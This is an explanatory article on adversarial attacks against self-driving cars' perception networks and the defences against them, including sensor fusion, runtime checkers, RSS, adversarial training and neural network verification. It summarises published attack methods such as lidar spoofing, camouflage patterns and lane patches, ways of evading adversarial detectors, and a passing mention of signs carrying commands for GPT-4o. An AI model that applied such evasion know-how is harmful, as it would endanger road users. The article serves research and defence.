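Research on these questions is sparse. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025, and list 17 on attacks against cameras, 17 on lidar, 7 on radar and 7 on fusion. They call fusion the least examined target, although by this count it ties with radar. Two of the seven fusion studies concern how a car works out its own position, and the other five concern detecting objects.

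Sixteen of the 48 papers propose a defence that uses several sensors, often without testing whether it would stop the attack. Only 15 include real-world tests. Khan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to cost and difficulty. Researchers need to synchronise specialised equipment to attack two sensors together, and companies don't publish their fusion software. Khan and colleagues also think many researchers have simply assumed redundancy is secure.

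Their own proposed attack has the same weakness. It would project an infrared image of a pedestrian for the camera while a spoofing device added matching points to the lidar data. They simulated this by pasting a picture of a pedestrian and a cluster of points into recorded street data. The model detected the fake pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

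However, the detector was PointPillars, which Khan and colleagues describe elsewhere in the review as a lidar-only method, so the false points may have produced the whole effect without the picture. Outside a simulation, the attacker would also have to get infrared light past the filters on car cameras and align the two signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. The experiment illustrates an idea but doesn't establish that a fused system would accept the false pedestrian.

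### When the sensors disagree

Designers must choose what the car should do when one sensor reports an obstacle and another doesn't. Suppose each sensor misses one in 1,000 real obstacles and reports an obstacle that isn't there on one in 1,000 clear stretches of road, and that all errors are independent.

| The car accepts an obstacle if | Real obstacles missed | Phantoms accepted | What an attacker can do with one sensor |
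|---|---|---|---|
| either of two sensors reports it | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 500 | Create phantoms |
| both sensors report it | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Hide obstacles |
| two of three sensors report it | about 1 in 333,000 | about 1 in 333,000 | Neither, unless another sensor also errs |

A car that brakes when either of two sensors reports an obstacle will sometimes brake for nothing, while one that waits for both to agree misses twice as many real obstacles as a car with a single sensor. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree keeps both kinds of error low, but only for objects that all three can detect. If radar doesn't detect a cardboard box, the car will brake only if both the camera and the lidar do. Only a camera can read a speed limit or see which traffic light is lit, so extra lidars and radars offer almost no protection on those tasks.

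When its sensors disagree, a car can take a middle course and slow down, which gives it time to get a clearer view from closer range. This makes both kinds of error less dangerous, but it also lets an attacker hold up traffic easily.

#### Checks for consistency

Designers can also look for physical signs that one sensor's data are false. A basic check projects lidar detections onto the camera image and tests whether they match objects there. This catches a false car on an empty road but not the frustum attack, because the attacker has chosen a position where the match will succeed.

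Other checks rely on solid objects blocking laser pulses. A defence called CARLO rejects a detected car if many pulses seem to have passed through it. Hallyburton and colleagues found that more than 99% of successful frustum attacks on fused detectors still worked after this check, because few pulses reach the space behind a real car anyway. They also found that attackers could use the check to hide real cars. Adding false points behind a real car made pulses seem to pass through it, so CARLO rejected it. With up to 200 false points, this worked in up to about 40% of attempts on cars 50 metres away.

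ShadowCatcher, another defence, examines the empty "shadow" that an object should leave in the lidar data. On the four fused detectors, it missed 58 to 91% of the frustum attacks and wrongly discarded 64 to 97% of real objects, which makes it unusable in a car. Its developers had not released the software, so Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt it, and they got worse results than the developers had reported. They attribute the difference partly to the original tests, which used the true positions of objects instead of a detector's imperfect output.

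A better check might compare apparent size with distance. In the example above, the false points moved a car from 25 to 32 metres without changing its size in the image. A car that looks 1.8 metres wide at 25 metres would have to be 2.3 metres wide to look the same at 32, which is closer to the width of a lorry. But smaller shifts are harder to detect this way. A 2-metre shift implies a width of 1.94 metres, which is still plausible for a large car. A second camera or a radar would measure distance separately, so the attacker would have to corrupt that measurement as well.

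### Tesla's cameras and Waymo's three kinds of sensor

Carmakers disagree about whether the extra sensors are worth having. Tesla stopped fitting radar to its most popular models in 2021 and began removing its ultrasonic parking sensors in 2022. Its driving system now relies on cameras, typically eight per car, and the company has never sold a car that uses lidar to drive.

Elon Musk has defended Tesla's reliance on cameras by arguing that people drive by sight and roads are built for them, so a good enough vision system should suffice. He has also called lidar expensive and unnecessary. In August 2025 he claimed that lidar and radar make cars less safe, because the software has to choose which sensor to use when their readings conflict. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's vision team, had said in 2021 that the company's radar occasionally produced bad readings and was by then holding the vision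 system back. He later added that every extra sensor adds work in supply, calibration and software.

Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar for redundancy and for driving in poor visibility. Its sixth-generation system, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and external microphones. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, and Waymo cut both to reduce costs. In July 2026, Waymo said it had begun testing the new system on Hyundai's Ioniq 5 with a specialist on board.

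Musk's point about conflicting sensors has some merit. In the table above, adding a sensor and trusting all its detections doubles the number of phantoms, and a poor radar would add even more. A carmaker whose radar mistakes bridges for obstacles may reasonably conclude that its cars brake more smoothly without it. But removing a sensor doesn't correct the errors of the one that remains. If the camera in a camera-only car misses a pedestrian, the car has no other type of sensor that could detect them. Musk also said that sensor conflicts were why Waymo couldn't drive on freeways, yet Waymo opened freeway rides to the public three months later. Officials blamed the later suspensions on work zones, not sensor conflicts.

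Several cameras provide some redundancy, since their views overlap and dirt may cover only one. But they still share many weaknesses, because they all depend on visible light and one network usually processes their images together.

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, attacked networks that combine six camera views into one map of the surroundings. They designed a pattern in simulation, printed it, and covered a full-size Audi with it. The networks missed the covered car in about 51% of the views in which they had detected it in its normal paint. The pattern had been designed using a different but closely related network, and none of the networks tested was Tesla's.

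Paint would affect a lidar much less, since the lidar would still return points from a car-shaped object. Against this attack, a car with lidar should be safer than one without, as long as its fusion method gives those points enough weight. Waymo's combination of sensors therefore probably makes many camera attacks harder, though no outsider has tested how much.

Neither company gives resistance to attack as a reason for its design in these public explanations. The dates also suggest that it was not the original motive. Google's test cars carried a lidar on the roof by 2010, three years before Szegedy and colleagues published their paper on adversarial examples. Tesla removed its radar two years after Tencent's sticker demonstration.

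## Can a simple checker limit the harm a fooled network does?

Lidar points from a camouflaged car don't help if the driving software gives them too little weight. One remedy is to also send the points to a much simpler program, called a runtime checker, that can apply the brakes. The network does the driving, and the checker intervenes only when a safety condition is about to fail. The developer then has to prove properties of the checker, which is feasible, rather than of the network.

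### A fast sorter and a slow one

The idea is older than deep learning. In 2001 Lui Sha of the University of Illinois illustrated it with list sorting in a paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A sophisticated sorting program may be fast but contain a bug, while bubble sort is slow but short enough to prove correct. Sha's system runs the fast program, checks whether the result is in order, and uses bubble sort if it isn't. The final list is always correct, and the system usually produces it quickly.

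Sha's Simplex architecture applies the same principle to machines. It has a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a safe but less capable controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

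Unlike a badly sorted list, a collision can't be corrected afterward, so the monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. If the safe controller can only brake, the monitor must act while the obstacle is still farther away than the car's stopping distance. Designers have to write a new switching rule for each kind of machine.

Simplex was designed to handle faulty controllers, not faulty perception. If a fooled network reports an empty road, a monitor that relies on the same report has no basis for switching to the backup controller. A checker for neural perception therefore needs a separate way to detect obstacles.

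### An obstacle doesn't need a name

Sha's group at Illinois asked how little a car has to perceive to avoid a collision. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins with official reports on four fatal crashes, including Uber's in Tempe. In each, the automation missed or disregarded an obstacle in the car's path: a lorry, a pedestrian, a roadside crash cushion and a white trailer.

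To avoid such a crash, the car needs to measure how far away the obstacle is and which stretch of road it blocks. It doesn't need to identify the obstacle, and height matters only if the car might fit underneath. The design allows any underestimate of distance, because that only makes the car brake early, but it allows only a small overestimate.

The researchers chose Depth Clustering, an existing geometric lidar method that separates the road from the objects on it. It works up each vertical column of lidar points and calculates the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the method treats that point and every point above it as part of an obstacle.

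The method can't mistake a tall object, such as a van, for road if two neighbouring beams hit its upright back. The line between those two points is at 90 degrees, the line between the last two points on the road is at 0, and the line joining the road to the van is at some angle A in between. The angle therefore changes by A and then by 90 − A, so one of the changes must be at least 45 degrees, which is well above the threshold.

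Whether two beams hit an object depends on its height, its distance and the spacing of the lasers. The researchers reduced this to a simple rule, under which detection is certain if

height ≥ a × distance + b,

where a and b come from the lidar's specifications and mounting. For the roof lidar in Waymo's public driving data, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, found that the minimum height was below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range. An obstacle at that distance must also be about 17 centimetres wide.

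They tested the method on 16 clear-weather scenes from the same data. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were not too close for the roof lidar to detect. An automatic comparison found that the method had detected 7,402 of these. The team inspected the other 163 by eye and decided that it had detected them too. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or out of place, and in the other ten the software had split one vehicle into two boxes.

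By the 3/n rule described earlier, no misses in 7,565 would put the true miss rate below about one in 2,500. But many of the objects are the same vehicles in successive frames, and the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves, so the test is weaker evidence than the count implies. The geometric proof is better evidence, although it covers only the step that separates road from obstacles. The program also filters out noise and groups points, and the proof does not cover whether those steps might discard a real obstacle.

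### When the checker brakes

Perception Simplex connects this detector to a complete driving system, version 5.0 of Baidu's Apollo. Each time either system updates its detections, the checker does the following:

1. It lists the obstacles that the lidar method has found.
2. For each one, it checks whether Apollo's detections cover the same stretch of road at a similar or shorter distance.
3. If they don't, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could meet before the car can stop.
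4. If they could, it applies the brakes, and releases them once Apollo detects the obstacle.

The design also limits the car's speed, so that the car can always stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

Bansal and colleagues tested the checker in a simulator with a stationary vehicle in the car's lane, at starting speeds from 5 to 40 metres a second and distances from 10 to 100 metres. In a third of the 2,400 runs, they made Apollo's output omit the obstacle. They had calculated a safe speed limit of 17.7 metres a second, about 64 km/h. Below that limit, the worst outcome for each speed and distance matched the outcome of braking immediately, so no braking could have prevented the remaining collisions. Above it, the checker did worse than immediate braking.

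The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road, though the checker would still brake.

### How far ahead the checker must detect obstacles

A car travels some distance before the brakes take effect and more while it slows down. With speed v, delay t and braking a,

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a).

At 15 metres a second (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², a vehicle travels 4.5 metres before it starts braking and another 18.75 metres before it stops, or about 23 metres in total. The checker must detect every relevant obstacle at least that far ahead. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so motorway driving requires a much longer detection range.

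| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 4.5 m | 19 m | 23 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 6 m | 33 m | 39 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 9 m | 75 m | 84 m |
| 36 m/s (130 km/h) | 11 m | 108 m | 119 m |

With a lidar range of 75 metres, the guarantee holds only up to about 28 metres a second (102 km/h). At 30 metres a second, a checker that first detected a stopped lorry at 75 metres would still reduce the impact speed to about 10 metres a second. At 36 metres a second, the car would hit the lorry at about 23 metres a second, which the people in the car might not survive.

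The limit can be much lower. The simulated lidar had fewer beams than Waymo's, and the safe speed of 17.7 metres a second implies that it was certain to detect the back of a car only within about 21 metres. The researchers assumed harder braking and almost no delay, but with the figures in the table, even 15 metres a second would be slightly too fast for that lidar.

Bad weather lowers the safe speed further. On a wet road where braking is half as strong, a car travelling at 15 metres a second needs 42 metres to stop. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth, which would reduce it to 7.5 metres and the safe speed to about 28 km/h.

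A developer can at least work out the sensor requirements before buying. If a service has to run at 130 km/h, the formula gives the range the sensor needs, and the detection rule gives the beam spacing.

### Attacks it should stop, and attacks it would not

Bansal and colleagues injected the errors themselves rather than attacking the network. This makes little difference to the checker, because it compares detections regardless of why one is missing. A patch that makes a camera network miss a car doesn't alter the lidar points that the checker uses.

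The checker should also catch two of the attacks on sensor fusion, though nobody has reported testing it against either. The altered traffic cone was still tall enough for the geometric rule to apply. The frustum attack moved a car from 25 to 32 metres in a fused network's output but left most of the real lidar points in place. In its tests on Waymo data, the Illinois group allowed distances to be too long by up to 10 centimetres plus 5%, or 1.35 metres for a car at 25 metres, so an error of 7 metres would count as a missed obstacle.

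The researchers exclude attacks on the lidar itself. A laser that removes an obstacle's points hides the obstacle from both the checker and the network. False points may work even better against the checker than against a neural detector, so an attacker could use them to stop the car.

The checker intervenes only if the network has failed to detect something. If an attack leaves the box around a pedestrian in place but changes its label to "plastic bag", Apollo's detections still cover the obstacle, and the checker does nothing even if the car drives on. It also would not intervene against the printed signs with commands for GPT-4o, because the model had detected the vehicle ahead.

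Geometry also cannot show what a sign means. A stop sign with a pattern on it returns the same lidar points as a clean one. The usual proposals are to use a map or to design the car to stay safe when it detects no sign, but both require more than an obstacle checker.

### Braking for nothing

In the simulator, the checker's main weakness was excessive caution. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) placed an obstacle in the next lane, close to the car's lane but not in the car's way. The car completed all ten runs with the driving network alone, but only one with the Perception Simplex checker, because the checker had no information about lanes and treated nearby obstacles as if they were in the car's path.

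The researchers then let the checker use the network's lane detections. The checker braked for an obstacle in the car's own lane, released the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignored anything farther away. The car completed seven of ten runs, though it took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5.

Safety standards normally forbid trusted components from relying on untrusted ones. Bansal and colleagues make an exception by letting the checker rely on untrusted lane detection, and prove that this preserves the original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent. The car still stops if only obstacle detection fails, but it may not if lane detection fails too. The researchers accept this risk because a car that misjudges its lane is already unsafe, just as it would be with broken brakes.

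The argument is reasonable for accidental faults but weaker for attacks. In the experiment, a single end-to-end network detected both the lanes and the obstacles, so an attacker might corrupt both with one pattern.

Lane detection is open to attack. In *WIP*, a 2021 work-in-progress paper, Liang, Jiao and colleagues put a patch resembling dirt on a simulated road and made OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, drift more than a metre sideways into the opposite lane. As a fallback, OpenPilot relied more on a path that the network predicted directly when its confidence in the lane lines fell. The patch lowered that confidence and also bent the predicted path, so the fallback steered the car the wrong way. An obstacle checker would not have helped either, unless something was in the opposite lane.

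Liang and colleagues noticed that confidence dropped before the car began to drift, and suggested using the drop as a warning. This would work against the patch they tested, but an attacker who knew about the warning could try to design a patch that keeps confidence high.

False alarms become a serious problem in a large fleet. Suppose a checker wrongly triggers an emergency stop on one lidar scan in a million, at ten scans a second. Each car would stop unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make more than 1,000 such stops daily, and some would cause rear-end collisions.

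Designers can require an obstacle to appear in several scans before the car brakes. Waiting for two more scans adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 6 metres, so the checker has to detect obstacles 6 metres farther away. The requirement filters out only brief errors, so a cloud of spray that lasts for many scans can still make the car brake.

Operators may respond to false alarms by weakening the protection. The Uber test car that crashed in Tempe was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber also programmed that software to wait one second before emergency braking, because of concern about false alarms. In simulations by Volvo, cited in the NTSB's investigation, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

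### Mobileye's rules for keeping a distance

Another kind of checker examines what the car is about to do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They argued that test driving could never prove a car safe enough, because showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

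RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It can't ensure that the car is never in one, since a car boxed in by traffic can't prevent others from hitting it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as a set of rules that, by a mathematical theorem, guarantee collisions are avoided when the rules are followed. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019), which applies a variant to driver assistance, acknowledges that everyone would have to obey the rules for a road to have no crashes at all.

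The rule for following another car assumes the worst. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, at rate f. The car behind accelerates at rate a for a response time t, then brakes at a gentler rate r. If their speeds are v₁ in front and v₂ behind, the gap must be at least

v₂ × t + ½ × a × t² + (v₂ + a × t)² / (2 × r) − v₁² / (2 × f).

Suppose both cars travel at 27 metres a second (97 km/h), with t = 0.3 seconds, a = 3, r = 6 and f = 8 m/s². The safe gap is then 27.5 metres. If the gap is shorter, RSS requires the car behind to make a proper response, which here means braking at rate r or harder once the response time has passed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying RSS, explains that a car may otherwise accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits.

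The safe gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the car in front can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the gap falls to about 12 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave such values to be settled with regulators.

The rule depends just as heavily on perception. In the frustum example, the true gap of 25 metres would violate the rule at 97 km/h, but the reported gap of 32 metres would satisfy it, so the car would not brake. If the network misses the car ahead completely, there is no gap to calculate. Mobileye's answer is to have at least two independent subsystems detect every object, which works as long as an attacker can't fool both.

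RSS covers one of the gaps in Perception Simplex. It restricts the car's actions, so a model that detected a vehicle ahead and then obeyed a sign that read "Proceed" would still have to keep its distance. The two designs complement each other because Perception Simplex checks that the car has detected the obstacle and RSS checks that it responds properly.

The rules also limit the harm from a misread traffic light. Under RSS, a car with a green light has priority but must still try to avoid a collision, so a car that mistakes red for green must brake for a vehicle it has detected in the junction, if it has room. But it may drive normally if the crossing traffic could still stop before the junction, even though those drivers have a green light and no reason to stop.

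### Checkers already in use

Carmakers and aircraft designers use several kinds of override, but few resemble the Illinois design. After workshops with Swedish carmakers, Borg and colleagues recommended safety cages, which keep a network's influence within fixed bounds. Some cages reject inputs that look unlike the training data, and others limit the commands that reach the steering and brakes. OpenPilot's controller has a maximum steering angle, but the attack by Liang and colleagues worked within that limit because steering gently into the wrong lane doesn't require an unusual command.

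| Design | Use | Who provides the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | Simulation and recorded data only | Its developers |
| Limits on steering commands | In OpenPilot, which owners can fit to ordinary cars | Published code |
| RSS | In driving software that Mobileye sells to carmakers | Mobileye |
| Check on every planned path | In Waymo's robotaxis | Waymo |
| Automatic ground collision avoidance | In F-16 fighters since 2014 | US Air Force |

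Waymo's checking layer is the closest thing to a simple checker on a driverless car in service, but Waymo says the layer uses AI, so an outsider couldn't calculate its limits as they could for a simple component. The layer is supposed to test each path against traffic laws, yet Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. To enforce the law on passing school buses, software has to recognise the bus, tell whether its lights are flashing, and decide correctly what the law requires.

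The F-16 system is closer to Sha's idea. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots. It has an easier task than a car's checker, because the terrain doesn't move and the system doesn't need a camera to find it. It rarely interferes with normal flying because it waits until a pilot would almost certainly have acted.

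### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Perception Simplex treats braking as the safe action. On a city street it usually is, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. Bansal and colleagues discuss a deer that jumps in front of the car. Once the network has detected the deer, the checker no longer intervenes, even if the car then hits it, because swerving or braking might cause a worse crash and the checker can't determine whether they would.

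A more elaborate fallback can also go wrong. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco while pulling over, a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer.

Designers would like the car to drive around an obstacle that the network has missed. Bansal and colleagues tried this in a second simulator by giving the planner the obstacle's position and having it compute a new path. The checker approved the path only if it met the safety conditions, and otherwise braked. The car completed 29 of 39 runs without an emergency stop. This design keeps the difficult planning outside the checker, but it works only if the planner changes lanes early enough.

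An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be another way of flying, such as abandoning a landing and climbing away. An override that acts on bad data can be fatal. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a fairly simple automatic function that used no neural network pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

Air taxis that land vertically are an intermediate case, because they can hover for as long as the battery allows. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the lidar method to them. The method is certain to detect an obstacle on the landing site if two consecutive lidar points return from it and its surfaces are too large to fit between the beams. The pilot or the software can then go elsewhere if the battery has enough charge to get there.

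## Can a network be trained or proved to resist attack?

A lidar checker doesn't make the camera network harder to fool, and lidar can't read a stop sign, so researchers have also tried to fix the network itself. Some train it on attacks, some add a filter to detect altered images, and others try to prove that no alteration below a stated size can change the network's output.

### Training on the worst case

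Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on labelled images. Adversarial training reduces its average error on the worst altered version of each image. Let L be the loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse, and y the correct label for image x. The developer looks for weights that minimise

the average, over all training images, of the maximum of L(f(x + d), y),

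where the maximum covers every alteration d no larger than e. Researchers call this a min-max problem, because the developer chooses weights to lower the loss while an imagined attacker chooses d to raise it.

Finding the exact maximum takes too long for a large network, so developers approximate it by repeating the fast gradient sign method in small steps and trimming the alteration back to size e after each one. They then train the network on the altered image with its correct label. With ten steps, a common choice, each update takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one. Ten steps may not find the worst alteration, so this training does not guarantee that the network will resist attack.

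Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a run in which the network began to overfit its training images. Its accuracy on new images under attack jumped after 100 passes through the training set, when the training steps became smaller, then fell as training continued.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The CIFAR-100 test has 100 classes and the same limit. The ImageNet test uses larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with a limit of 4 steps.

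| Network | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, leader in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10, leader in April 2026 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, leader in April 2026 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, most robust entry | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The first three rows come from RobustBench's 2020 rankings, the CIFAR-100 figures from its list for that test, and the ImageNet figures from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026). The CIFAR-10 leader dates from 2024 and was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the original 50,000. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June, so progress on this test has slowed.

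A score under attack is only an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it. The second-place CIFAR-10 entry scores 75.3% against AutoAttack, more than the leader, but 73.1% against an attack adapted to its design. The ImageNet entry uses the same method, and Bunzel's study gives only its AutoAttack score, so that figure may also be too high.

A perfect score is unrealistic, however, because at eight brightness steps some of these tiny pictures no longer look like what they were. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading network, gave the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled it to a few people and to GPT-4. Assuming they would have read all the other images correctly, their average score would be about 90%. That puts the network about 17 points below human performance, compared with 26 below a perfect score.

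#### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel looked this up for 184 of the 186 networks on RobustBench. Where he could match the design exactly, adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the test, and by 8.5 points on ImageNet. The ordinary scores come from published papers with different training recipes, so the gaps are approximate. The average accuracy of robust networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures rose from 63% for those published in 2019 to 77% for those published in 2024.

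The loss of accuracy is larger in comparison with the best ordinary classifiers, which get 99.5% of CIFAR-10 right. The RobustBench leader makes over 12 times as many mistakes as they do on unaltered pictures. Even if one of these ordinary classifiers failed on every attacked image, it would make fewer mistakes overall than the leader unless attackers had altered more than about 7% of the images. Far fewer than 7% of the frames a car records will ever contain an attack. A developer might still accept the extra mistakes if an attacker could choose the moment when an error would kill someone, but would then need some other protection against those mistakes.

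The scores are also a poor measure of resistance to stickers, because AutoAttack makes only small changes to each pixel. A developer can train on images with stickers instead, but has to choose which alterations to include beforehand, and the network may still fail on others. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, fooled a network trained against small pixel changes by drawing a single straight line across handwritten digits.

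### Detectors that the attacker can also study

A developer can leave the network unchanged and add a second model that labels each image as clean or altered. By early 2017, several teams had reported that such detectors worked. Later that year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past all ten of the detectors they tested.

Gilmer and colleagues explain the reversal by who moves first. If the attacker settles on a method without regard to the defender's model, the altered images have stable statistical traits, and a detector can learn them from samples. But if the attacker moves second, the method can depend on the detector, and no fixed set of traits remains to learn. In practice, the attacker only has to add a term to the objective and minimise

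(loss for the wrong label) + c × (detector's suspicion score),

where c sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. The detector is usually a neural network itself, so the attacker can compute its gradient just as easily.

Other defences failed because they only made the gradient hard to compute. If a defence rounds pixel values, for example, a tiny change in a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. An attacker can get around this by computing the gradient with a smooth approximation of the rounding step. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference relied on making gradients hard to compute, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly. The same technique lowered the score of the second-placed network on RobustBench.

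Researchers still propose detectors for cars. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the cameras of two driving agents in the CARLA simulator in three ways: blur like that caused by loud sound in a stabilised camera, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and small pixel changes that create ghost objects. On a 1,130-metre route, the attacks cut driving scores by up to 99%, although the agents' other sensors worked normally. The team's detector compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, compares each frame with the previous one, and then labels the frame as clean or as one of the three attacks.

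By Gilmer's argument, the detector should do well against the blur and the stripes, because neither depends on the model under attack. The attackers in this study couldn't query the driving agent or see its weights. Sahu and colleagues accept that an attacker could adapt to such a detector, but doubt that anyone could do the necessary computation in real time. That reply is reasonable for interference with a moving car's electronics, but weaker for a printed pattern, which an attacker can spend several weeks preparing before putting it up.

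The car also has to respond when the detector raises an alarm. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt, but then an attacker who only wants to stop the car can do so by setting off the detector.

### A proof worked by hand

Training and detection leave open whether some untried attack would succeed. Formal verification can settle that for a stated set of inputs. Most vision networks are built from ReLU neurons, which add up weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here is a network with one input x, the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 1, and two such neurons:

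h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)

score = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂.

The network reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. Suppose the true brightness is 0.5 and an attacker can change it by up to 0.1. The simplest method of proof carries the whole range of possible inputs through the network, one operation at a time.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 0.6 |
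| 2x − 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 − 2x | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.2 |
| score | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The lowest calculated score is below zero, so the proof fails even though no attack exists. A score of −0.1 would need both neurons to output 0.2, but h₁ does so only when x is 0.6 and h₂ only when x is 0.4. The method treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same pixel.

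A complete solver, one that always reaches the right answer given enough time, deals with this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0.5, then h₂ is zero, h₁ is at most 0.2, and the score is at least 0.1. If x is below 0.5, then h₁ is zero and the score is again at least 0.1. The two cases cover every input, so the attacker can't hide the pedestrian.

Each neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Solvers therefore use branch and bound, which computes bounds for each case and splits the case further only if the bounds don't settle it.

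Better bounds reduce the number of splits. For each neuron, a solver can store a straight line that the neuron's output never exceeds, instead of two numbers. In the example, h₁ is at most x − 0.4 and h₂ is at most 0.6 − x. When the solver adds the two lines, x cancels out and leaves 0.2, so the score is at least 0.1 and no split is needed.

### From Reluplex to VNN-COMP

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, which extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints to ReLU neurons and considered a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when necessary. They tested it on experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original system looks up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which 45 small networks reproduce in a few megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons. It takes five inputs describing the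 positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and chooses among five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn.

One of the ten properties is that the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The property covers a range of distances and speeds, including combinations that nobody has recorded. Early runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

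*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082. The best tools now work in much the same way, combining linear bounds computed on graphics processors with branch and bound.

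| Benchmark | Weights and other constants | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |

The table gives the sizes of the networks that the organisers set as problems, so the last row does not mean that anyone can prove VGG16 robust in general. Some of the VGG16 problems change a single pixel, which leaves few neurons uncertain however large the network is, while others change all 150,528 input values. The transformers are tiny but hard to verify, and their proposers had to cut so many layers that the models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

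The problems closest to driving are also small. The traffic sign benchmark uses networks with weights restricted mostly to +1 and −1, and its 45 problems cover nine photographs, each at five sizes of alteration. A benchmark based on the YOLO detector replaces most of the network with a much smaller one and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A high-definition camera frame has about 770 times as many values. The property to be proved is that at least one box still identifies the object.

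A safety case that relies on a solver also depends on the solver being correct. Under the competition's stricter rule for counterexamples, three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 wrong or unsupported answers, though the winner gave none. The organisers also found counterexamples that fooled a network on one computer but not on another, because the two machines rounded numbers differently. In the long run, they want solvers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

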